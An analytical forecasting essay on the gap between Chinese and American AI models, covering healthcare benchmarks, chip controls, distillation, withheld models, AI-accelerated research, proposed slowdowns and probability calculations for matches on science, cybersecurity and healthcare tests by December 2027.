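The Chinese government is also pushing adoption. In October 2025, five national agencies set a goal of AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment in nearly all primary care institutions by 2030, Xinhua reports. Family doctors at these institutions have heavy paperwork and too few colleagues, so they have more to gain from an imperfect assistant than doctors at well-staffed hospitals do.

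Companies say they limit what the AI may do. In *AI诊疗（上）：当医院来了“AI新同事”* (杨, 2026), the head of one Chinese online clinic says a doctor must approve everything the AI produces and is responsible for the result. JD Health, a large online health company, says its AI gives advice for reference and doesn't make diagnoses. These are the companies' accounts of their own practice, and the legal rules may differ. If doctors do check everything, patients depend more on how carefully those busy doctors read the AI's work than on which model is strongest.

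### Why high scores may not help patients

A test conversation contains the facts a model needs, or at least enough for a physician to write a checklist, but real patients leave things out and misunderstand the reply. In a randomised trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of written scenarios when researchers gave them the text directly. Members of the public who used the same models on the same scenarios named one only about a third of the time, no better than people who looked for help elsewhere. That drop of about 60 percentage points is much larger than an eight-point difference between two models on HealthBench Professional.

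This makes the models' weakness at asking for missing information more worrying than that skill's small share of the marks suggests. A Chinese model that knew slightly less than the test's leader but asked better questions could easily help patients more.

Average scores also hide rare bad answers. When OpenAI asked o3 each HealthBench question 16 times and counted only the worst answer, o3's score fell by about a third. A patient usually asks once and can't tell whether the answer is bad.

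Chinese hospitals report better results with AI, but mostly on intermediate measures, such as how many lung nodules doctors find, rather than on patients' health. Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou told 杨 that its doctors miss about 18% fewer lung nodules with an AI system that reads scans. This is the hospital's own figure, and the system is not a chatbot like Kimi or DeepSeek. In another of 杨's examples, from a hospital in Shandong, AI found a 3-millimetre nodule that a doctor had missed, and the patient had surgery. Nodules that small are usually harmless, so finding more of them may also lead to unnecessary operations.

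Randomised trials can separate such effects from a real benefit, but few measure health directly. In a trial with about 2,000 people in China, Xinge Tao and colleagues tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The chatbot shortened consultations by more than a quarter, which is useful in a crowded hospital but doesn't show that patients recovered faster.

Trials also take much longer than the time between model releases. In 2025, Nature Medicine published a randomised trial of GPT-4 as an aid to doctors, two years after OpenAI released the model. A trial of K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.2 Astra that began now would probably produce results after the forecast's last settlement date, December 2027. By then, hospitals would be choosing between newer models.

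## What could close or widen the gap within a year

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, even though Chinese laboratories have far less computing power. Tighter chip controls and AI-assisted research could widen that gap during 2027. A deliberate slowdown by American companies would narrow it the most, but they have only proposed one so far. Efficient methods and distillation mainly help Chinese laboratories keep up.

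| Cause | Likely effect on the gap | Could it affect models released by December 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and chip controls | Widen it | Yes, mostly later in the year |
| Efficient Chinese methods | Narrow it slightly | Yes, until American laboratories adopt them |
| Distillation | Keep it from growing | Probably does already |
| American companies holding models back | Narrow only the public gap | Yes, within weeks |
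| AI-assisted research | Widen it, by an uncertain amount | Yes |
| Limits on American models | Narrow it | Only if companies adopt strict limits soon |

### Computing power and chip controls

A laboratory with more computing power can train larger models and run more experiments at once. Most estimates of the American advantage in computing power fall between six and nine times. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at about nine.

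Spending plans suggest that the US advantage won't disappear soon. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year, an average of more than $160 billion each.

Individual data centres differ just as much. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers, but has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028, which is after the forecast's last settlement date.

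China has an advantage in electricity that could help it narrow the gap, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction in the United States. Plentiful electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but doesn't give it more chips. Power plants and data centres also take a long time to build, so electricity will probably matter more after 2027.

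Export controls could affect the gap sooner, because Chinese companies also use American chips that they rent abroad or smuggle. The US government moved against both practices in November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. A new rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department also restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying such computing power to Chinese customers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the export controls, The Decoder reports.

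Rhodium Group projects that if Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the American advantage will peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. If Washington enforces the controls strictly and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's older H200 chip, the advantage will reach 12-fold in 2027. Rhodium Group thinks something between the two is most likely.

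Under the strict policy, Chinese companies would have 7/12, or 58%, as much computing power as under the relaxed one. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The square root of 0.58 is 0.76, so by this rough calculation Chinese research would be about a quarter slower under the strict policy than under the relaxed one.

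Over a full year, that would add about three months to the gap. The effect by December 2027 would probably be smaller, because laboratories would keep the chips they already own and some of the year's models are presumably in training now. A delay in Chinese progress is enough to affect a one-year forecast, and Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can cause one but can't secure lasting American leadership.

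Chinese chips could make up some of the shortfall. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them. If so, training on domestic chips is possible, but China may still not have enough of them. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, describes a new cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in Zhengzhou. If used only to answer users' requests, the cluster could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand. Meeting all of it would take one to two million such chips, so Chinese companies have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

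Computing power has been an imperfect guide to the gap so far. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more computing power. They didn't catch up on Epoch AI's index. But they also didn't fall more than five months further behind every year, as they would have if American research had been 1.9 times as fast throughout. The American speed advantage may have been smaller in the past, when AI did less of the research. Even so, something has probably been helping Chinese laboratories keep up.

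### Doing more with less

One explanation is that Chinese laboratories learned to use their chips more efficiently because they had fewer of them. A good example is attention, which a language model uses to relate each word fragment in a text to the earlier ones. A text of 100,000 fragments requires about 5 billion comparisons, and a text ten times as long requires about 500 billion. If the model compared each fragment with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones, the longer text would require about 2 billion comparisons, plus the work of selecting those fragments.

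The analyst Brendan Burke told Fortune that Chinese laboratories found methods that make these calculations about ten times simpler. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also quotes Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI. Kanitkar said Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 handle around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the price of American models.

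Those figures measure cost more than ability. Attention is only part of the cost of running a model, so the whole model doesn't become ten times cheaper to run. The remaining 25% of engineering tasks are presumably the hardest, and the forecast's science question depends on such tasks.

Kimi K3 isn't an obvious example of efficiency either. According to scaling01, Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, said that Claude Opus and GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has almost twice as many. scaling01 thinks Truell meant Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and that later GPT models are closer to Kimi K3's size. If that's right, Moonshot needed a much larger model to beat Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot chose.

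More efficient methods could improve Chinese models within a year, but they are less likely to narrow the gap for long. Anyone can study the design of an open-weight model, so American laboratories can adopt the same methods and run them on far more chips.

### Distillation

Another explanation is that Chinese laboratories learn from American models. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on a large scale by buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and training their own models on the answers. The agencies said the companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, and that this had allowed DeepSeek to understate its training cost as $5.6 million.

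Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own research. Anthropic has also repeatedly said it traced distillation to Chinese laboratories. None of this shows how much distillation improved the models. The agencies' "billions" is an estimate of what the capabilities are worth, and nobody can convert it into a gap in benchmark points or months.

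scaling01 looked for indirect evidence in the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's and Z.ai's scores have risen faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite the Americans' greater resources. Distillation could explain this, but so could the ordinary advantage of following, since the leader has already shown which approaches work. The index also covers many skills that are easy to practise, and scaling01 picked the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories.

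Kratsios more specifically accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Claude Fable 5. Any such training can have had only a limited effect, because a suspension in June left Fable 5 available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stage of training, but older Claude models would have had much more time to influence the earlier stages.

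Copying a stronger model's answers works best on tasks that model usually gets right. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the copier needs some way to pick out the few correct answers. A program can do this for some code and mathematics, but not for most medical advice or research plans. American safeguards also keep almost all advanced hacking out of the answers, as The Decoder points out.

Distillation also takes time and can't start until a laboratory has access to the model, so a laboratory that only copied would always be behind. If an American company used a new model internally for six weeks before selling it, and a Chinese laboratory then needed three months to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result, the Chinese model would come out four and a half months after the American one was ready.

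Chinese laboratories also improve models themselves. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking and K3.1 Pro's at the command line seem to have come largely from the companies' own further training, though distillation probably gives them a cheap starting point. If American companies found a way to block distillation, the gap would probably grow within a few months, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

### Models that companies hold back

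The six weeks in the example are how long Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the company announced it. Other American models have also been ahead of anything on sale. An internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. In November, OpenAI published data on an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra does (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi, 2026).

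In July, scaling01 suggested that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. They had a reason to wait because it was unclear how the government would treat models that could help with hacking or weapons. scaling01 guessed that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. Both were on sale by October, which is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it.

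Safety problems have also delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, according to Parrack. The government can also remove models that are already on sale, but the June suspension lasted only 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A delay of several months could settle a forecast question by itself, but an 18-day interruption couldn't, because the two checks are 30 days apart.

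Chinese laboratories also hold some models back, but the known cases are smaller. Moonshot has not released one version of K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai and Alibaba have delayed models by two weeks or less. These companies probably have less reason to wait, since they need customers and their models raise fewer new dangers when stronger American ones already exist. But they publish little about their internal models, so a longer delay could go unnoticed.

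If American companies hold models back for longer, the gap between released models will shrink while the gap that includes unreleased models stays the same. The forecast questions count only released models, so longer delays make a Yes more likely.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An internal model can also help its maker build the next one, which could let the leader pull away. The most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published on 22 November (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

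loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

OpenAI measured the loss, or prediction error, of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

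AI may not have caused the break, though. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and fixed the problem in the spring of 2026. By gw's account, it then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it hadn't yet exploited. Mowshowitz's observation that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, fits this explanation. If gw is right, much of the jump was a one-time catch-up that OpenAI can't repeat in 2027.

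Part of the break could also come from how it was measured. During this period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into fragments, and it admits that its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break but doesn't rule it out.

Lower loss doesn't translate directly into higher test scores, either. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the recent break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's. The loss data are therefore weak evidence that American test scores will rise seven times as fast.

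A more modest acceleration would still matter. Suppose AI makes research 50% faster at the leading laboratory and 25% faster at a follower that starts seven months behind. After a year, the leader has made as much progress as it would have in 18 months at the old pace, and the follower as much as in 15. The difference in ability has grown from seven months of old-pace progress to ten, an increase of over 40%. But the leader now makes that much progress in less than seven months, so the time since it was at the follower's current level is slightly shorter than before. The forecast questions measure the gap in points, not time, so this would make a Yes less likely.

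Whether a follower really gains less depends partly on how quickly research methods spread. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model only months after OpenAI introduced the first model of that kind. But using an idea at full scale can take longer than copying it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts begun that year, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 with reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the same advance reached Anthropic about a year later. If it took that long to spread between two American rivals, a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips could easily wait as long for the next one.

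Laboratories also keep more of their methods secret now. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The removal makes the results harder to check, but it suggests that Anthropic has methods its competitors would find useful.

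Chinese laboratories have their own AI models that are useful for research. In July, according to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the small programs that make AI calculations run efficiently on a chip. Faster kernels let a laboratory run more experiments on the same hardware, which helps most when it can't buy more.

AI-assisted research will probably widen the gap during 2027, because American laboratories have better models and more chips to run them on. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and one important idea that spread quickly could cancel it.

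### What a slowdown would do

Fear of this kind of acceleration has led the American companies to discuss slowing down. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Companies would need to have safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki had already suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

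Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss data and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. American scores could therefore keep rising under such a limit.

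A limit that actually slowed the leaders would have a large effect. The table starts with Chinese models seven months behind and measures progress in months at today's pace.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | Full | 4 months |
| Half | Full | 1 month |
| Half | Three-quarters | 4 months |
| None | Full | None, after 7 months |

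The fourth row may be more realistic than the third. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models for answers to copy and ideas to follow, an American slowdown would slow them too. They would also find it harder to lead than to catch up, so even a complete American stop wouldn't necessarily put them far ahead.

Americans disagree about whether their country could slow AI research without falling behind China. Parrack thinks it could, because its greatest advantage is computing power rather than its lead of a few months. A company that slowed its research could keep its chips and speed up again later. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says any slowdown would require China to hold back as well. Anthropic's position, as Rhodium Group describes it, is that the United States can slow down without falling behind only if tighter chip controls slow China at the same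 time. The effects of the slowdown and the chip controls would then partly cancel out, and the gap might hardly change.

A slowdown large enough to decide the forecast questions looks unlikely by December 2027. The companies haven't agreed on a measure or a limit, and the first limit could be too high to affect most models due next year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models in November. But a serious accident could quickly change the companies' minds, and the June suspension shows the government can act within days.

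## Making and scoring a short-range forecast

By December 2027, Chinese models have roughly a 9% chance of matching Western ones on the science question, an 18% chance on the cybersecurity question and a 25% chance on the healthcare question. These estimates start from the present gap on each test and allow for how much it could change within a year. Earlier predictions about China catching up suggest that a match on a single test is much more likely than general parity.

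### How earlier predictions turned out

The table lists six predictions whose results are known or nearly known.

| Source | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on RAND's site, 2024 | 30% chance that a Chinese model would reach Arena's overall top three within a year | Happened in January 2025 |
| State of AI Report, 2024 | An open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year | Happened in January 2025, by less than a point on each of three tests |
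| RAND, spring 2025 | Chinese models would probably match American ones that year | Didn't happen on Epoch AI's index |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | A Chinese laboratory would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard within a year | Happened in July 2026, for web pages only |
| Dario Amodei, 2026 | No Chinese laboratory would approach the best American models until about January 2027 | Too slow on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 came within three points in July |
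| Rob Lee, July 2026 | A Chinese open-weight model would be on par with Mythos by the end of the year | Happened on UK AISI's simulated networks |

The predictions that came true were each about one ranking, a few tests or one kind of work. RAND made the only prediction about general parity with a fixed deadline, and it failed. Six predictions are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern matters because each of the three forecast questions depends on a single test or index.

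Two of the successes were narrow. The open-source model that beat o1 was DeepSeek-R1, and State of AI Report shows it ahead by 79.8% to 79.2%, 97.3% to 96.4% and 49.2% to 48.9%. These were DeepSeek's own figures, and none of the leads would count if surpassing o1 required a margin of five points. Air Street Press (2025) also made the 2025 prediction easier to meet when it announced that year's report. It shortened the wording to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard", which a ranking of web pages satisfies more easily than it does the original.

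RAND's prediction looks better on the measure behind Stanford's 2.7% gap, but that percentage means little. In March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena's ranking with 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The 2.7% seems to be the 39-point difference divided by 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating and reduce the gap to 1.6% without any model changing. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer Opus 4.6 in about 56 of 100 comparisons between the two.

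Other predictions aren't due yet, including Justin Lin's for 2029 to 2031 and the one by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for 2027. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that American closed laboratories will "clearly draw ahead", and that Chinese open-weight laboratories will be the first to have trouble raising money. The American lead has grown since then, so the first prediction looks right so far.

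### The projections of July 2026

The most precise predictions came from scaling01, who extended trend lines through past scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis index. The main target was an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview. For each predicted date of reaching that score, scaling01 gave a 90% range.

| Projection | Central date | 90% range | Position in early December |
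|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot reaches ECI 161 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November to 22 February | Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 159, by a rough estimate |
| Z.ai reaches ECI 161 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October to 21 April | Open |
| The Chinese trend line reaches ECI 161 | 7 March 2027 | 28 December to 18 June | Open |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | February 2027 | – | Looks unlikely, with a gap of about 12 points |
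| Chinese models pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index | Late 2027 | – | The gap has grown from 3 points to about 12, mostly because the index changed |
| Chinese models pass American ones on the ECI | Never, on current trends | – | The gap has grown from about 5 points to about 15 |

The ECI estimate for K3.1 Pro comes from two models scored on both indexes. Kimi K3 scores 44 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index and 157.3 on the ECI, while GPT-6 Astra scores 57 and 169. One Artificial Analysis point therefore equals about 0.9 ECI points, and K3.1 Pro's Artificial Analysis score of 46 converts to an ECI of about 159. The estimate could easily be wrong by two or three points, so Moonshot may already have reached 161.

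If it hasn't, it will probably miss the central date. EconoTimes reports that limits on advanced computing could lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not come out until 2027.

A score of 161 would no longer put a Chinese company level with the leaders. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. If the estimate for K3.1 Pro is right, it trails the best American model by about 15 points, whereas Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 by about five in July.

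People were much better at guessing the score of a model that had just come out. Before Epoch AI published a score for Kimi K3, scaling01 guessed 156 to 157, scaling01's readers guessed 158 to 159, and another commentator, Teortaxes, guessed 157 to 158. Epoch AI later gave it 157.3, within about a point of all three guesses. But everyone already knew how the model had done on other tests. Forecasters of a model that doesn't exist yet have no such results, and they also have to guess when it will come out.

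### Why a few months are hard to forecast

Trends in AI can look smooth over several years, but few releases matter in any one quarter. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, counts 324 open-weight models, only 23 of which beat every earlier open model on the Artificial Analysis index. A forecast for March 2027 may depend on whether one or two Chinese labs finish a model by January.

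A single release or a change to the test can shift the gap substantially. In October, Artificial Analysis calculated that the release of K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three. The revision of the index reversed that reduction within days.

Testers also revise old scores. Epoch AI reversed the order of two leading American models months after both came out. It first scored all versions of GPT-5.2 together at 152.0, two points below Gemini 3 Pro, but by September 2026 it put GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, two points above Gemini 3 Pro. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a first score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, three points below its present score.

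Small revisions have large effects on projected dates. Epoch AI's estimate of Kimi K3's score was 1.8 points higher than scaling01's. scaling01 put Moonshot's improvement at 13.8 points a year. At that rate, a trend line starting 1.8 points higher would reach any target almost seven weeks sooner.

The leaders' pace is also unsteady. Anthropic gained 11.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 28 a year, twice the pace that Epoch AI had found for the frontier. A forecaster who expected the usual 14 points a year would have placed November's best American model at about 168, six points too low. The forecast for late 2027 depends heavily on whether the faster pace lasts, and five months of one company's releases are too little evidence to tell.

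The indexes give different results even for the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, and the narrowest in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 other benchmarks and finds the smallest gap in January 2025, one month after the first analysis's largest. It also puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, rather than 2.2. Analysts disagree about when the gap was smallest, so a projected crossing date can't be trusted to within a few months.

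### The chance of a lead on a given day

A forecast should therefore be a probability, and a simple calculation gives one. In scaling01's figures for July, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 155.5 ECI points, 4.5 behind Fable 5 at 160. Suppose both countries' models improve equally fast, so the expected gap on a future day is still 4.5 points.

Either side's actual score may turn out higher or lower than expected, because of a lucky release date, an unusually good model or a measurement error. If those errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 points on each side, the standard deviation of the gap is:

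√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The Chinese model leads if the errors favour it by more than 4.5 points, which is 1.06 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of this is about 14%. With errors of 2 points on each side, the standard deviation of the gap is 2.8 points and the chance falls to about 6%. Most readers would find errors of 2 and 3 points equally plausible, but assuming 3 instead of 2 more than doubles the chance of a Chinese lead.

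The calculation is for a future day when the competing models are still unknown. Testers can be much surer about two existing models because they can run both on the same tests. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although Lee's first scores for them were close, at 166 and 164. Most of the 14% must therefore come from uncertainty about what the laboratories will release next.

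With the current gap of about 15 points and errors of 3 points on each side, the chance of a Chinese lead is about 0.02%. That figure is too low, because the score for K3.1 Pro is only an estimate and Fable 5.2 just beat the trend by six points. With errors of 5 points, the chance is 1.7%. A general Chinese lead in the next few months is therefore very unlikely, but the exact chance depends on rare surprises that a normal distribution describes badly.

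### The chance of leading in three fields at once

The prediction about science, cybersecurity and healthcare requires Chinese models to lead in all three fields on the same day. If each lead has a 14% chance and the fields are independent, the chance of all three is 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.3%. If a lead in one field always comes with leads in the other two, the chance is 14%.

The truth lies between these figures because the same general models compete in every field, and a much better model is usually at least somewhat better at everything. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photographs. The similarity across such different tasks suggests that the lags have a common cause.

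Scores in different fields don't move exactly together either. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering when its general score was 166. Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra in general but three points ahead in software engineering. Differences of a few points can easily change who leads in one field when the overall gap is 4.5 points.

Correlation measures how closely the fields move together, from 0 (independently) to 1 (perfectly). If the correlation between each pair of fields is 0.5, the chance of leading in all three is about 3%. If it is 0.8, the chance is about 7%. Multiplying the chances for the three fields usually gives an estimate that is far too low, while using the chance for a single field gives one that is too high.

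With today's 15-point gap and errors of 5 points, Chinese models have a 1.7% chance of matching or surpassing Western ones in each field. The chance that they do so in all three is at most 1.7%, and practically zero if the fields are independent. These figures apply the overall gap to every field, which understates the chance in healthcare, where the scores are much closer.

### Forecasts for the three questions

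The forecast questions are about matching, which is easier than leading. The same calculation works with points on each test instead of ECI points, given an expected gap and a standard deviation for how far the gap might move.

| Field | Expected gap | Largest gap that counts as a match | Standard deviation after 3, 6 and 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 29 to 35 points | 10 points | 10, 13 and 16 points |
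| Cybersecurity | 12 to 21 points | 5 points | 8, 10 and 12 points |
| Healthcare | 8 to 10 points | 5 points | 4, 5 and 6 points |

For science and healthcare, the lower figure is the autumn gap, and the higher one allows for the American models released in November. The cybersecurity range assumes a lag of four to seven months and a gain of about three points a month by the leading models on the Cyber Index. That monthly gain is a guess, so anyone entering the forecast would do better to use that day's leaderboard gap instead of the range.

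The standard deviations are judgements based on recent changes. The science gap moved by 14 points between July and October. K3.1 Pro scored 23 points more than Kimi K3 on the Cyber Index and about seven more on HealthBench Professional. The deviations grow more slowly than they would if each quarter's change were independent, because when one side releases a good model, the other usually responds with one of its own.

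These assumptions give the ranges below, each with a single forecast in brackets for scoring. The March forecasts for cybersecurity and healthcare are below the middle of their ranges because a match must also hold 30 days earlier, on 3 February, and few new Chinese models are likely by then.

| Field | 5 March 2027 | 5 June 2027 | 5 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1–3% (2%) | 3–7% (5%) | 6–12% (9%) |
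| Cybersecurity | 2–19% (8%) | 5–24% (14%) | 9–28% (18%) |
| Healthcare | 11–23% (13%) | 16–27% (20%) | 20–31% (25%) |

Science has the lowest chance because K3.1 Pro would need to gain 19 points on the leader. A rise in both models' scores won't narrow the gap enough by itself. In October, the leader's odds of success were 3.3 times K3.1 Pro's. If that ratio stayed the same while the leader rose to 90%, K3.1 Pro would score about 73%, leaving it 17 points behind.

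The science question may well become void first. Between July and October the best Western score rose from 22% to 63%, a sixfold increase in the odds of success. Another sixfold increase would take the score to about 91%, above the 90% limit. That could happen before the March date, and is more likely to happen before the June and December dates. The forecasts apply only if the question stays open, as it might if Artificial Analysis replaces the test with a harder one.

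The range is widest in cybersecurity. Safeguards on American models may lower their scores, and Z.ai has shown that training aimed at security can produce a large gain within a few months. But Moonshot removed security tasks from K3.1 Pro's training, and OpenAI's newest models have just made another jump in their ability to attack networks, though it isn't clear how much of that jump will appear on an index of defensive work.

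Healthcare has the highest chance partly because HealthBench Professional doesn't seem to separate stronger models from weaker ones very sharply. In an example from Epoch AI, a gain of 10 ECI points raises the expected score by 20 points on a test of this kind and by 47 on one that separates models more sharply. So a match in healthcare would be weaker evidence of equal ability than a match on the science test.

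Baichuan's results suggest that extra training on graded medical conversations could also close a gap of three points beyond the margin. But the November models may already have raised the leading score, and nobody has yet shown that Qwen4-Max is better at medicine than K3.1 Pro.

Surpassing is much less likely than matching because it requires a lead as large as the margin. Even with the smaller starting gaps, the chance of surpassing by December 2027 is about 1% in science, 2% in healthcare and 8% in cybersecurity.

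The chance of a match in all three fields in December 2027 can't be higher than the 9% for science. It would be 0.4% if the fields were independent, and is about 3% with a correlation of 0.5 between them.

All of these figures are based on Western and Chinese models improving equally fast on average. AI-assisted research could make them too high, and a real slowdown by American companies could make them much too low.

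### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The forecasters who gave a Chinese model a 30% chance of reaching Arena's top three scored (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, on that question. One bad score doesn't show that they were wrong to say 30%, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

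Predictions without probabilities are harder to score fairly. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Treating every forecast as 100% certain and each partial hit as half right gives a Brier score of 0.38, worse than answering 50% every time. The forecasters surely weren't certain of every prediction, and they probably chose bold ones on purpose, but readers can't tell which ones they thought likely.

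The nine forecasts above can be compared with two simple baselines. One gives Chinese models a 0% chance every time, and the other gives them 60%, which roughly matches the tone of the July headlines.

| Forecaster | Score if no match occurs | Score if the only match is in healthcare in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The nine forecasts above | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| 0% every time | 0 | 0.111 |
| 60% every time | 0.360 | 0.338 |

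If no match occurs, the person who always said 0% wins narrowly. A single match would put that person behind. In either case, the score would clearly show that 60% was too high, but not whether 9% was a better forecast for science than 15%.

Nine forecasts also provide less information than nine independent ones would, because the same few models will decide all of them and a match in June makes one in December more likely. Forecasters should leave void questions out of the average. They should also keep their original figures and score later changes separately, or they could improve their record by revising a forecast once the result is nearly certain.

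### When to change the forecasts

A new test result should change a forecast more than a new opinion about the race. To show by how much, here is the June healthcare forecast for different expected gaps, with the standard deviation kept at 5 points.

| Expected gap on HealthBench Professional | Chance of a match in June 2027 |
|---|---|
| 12 points | 8% |
| 8 points | 27% |
| 5 points | 50% |
| 3 points | 66% |

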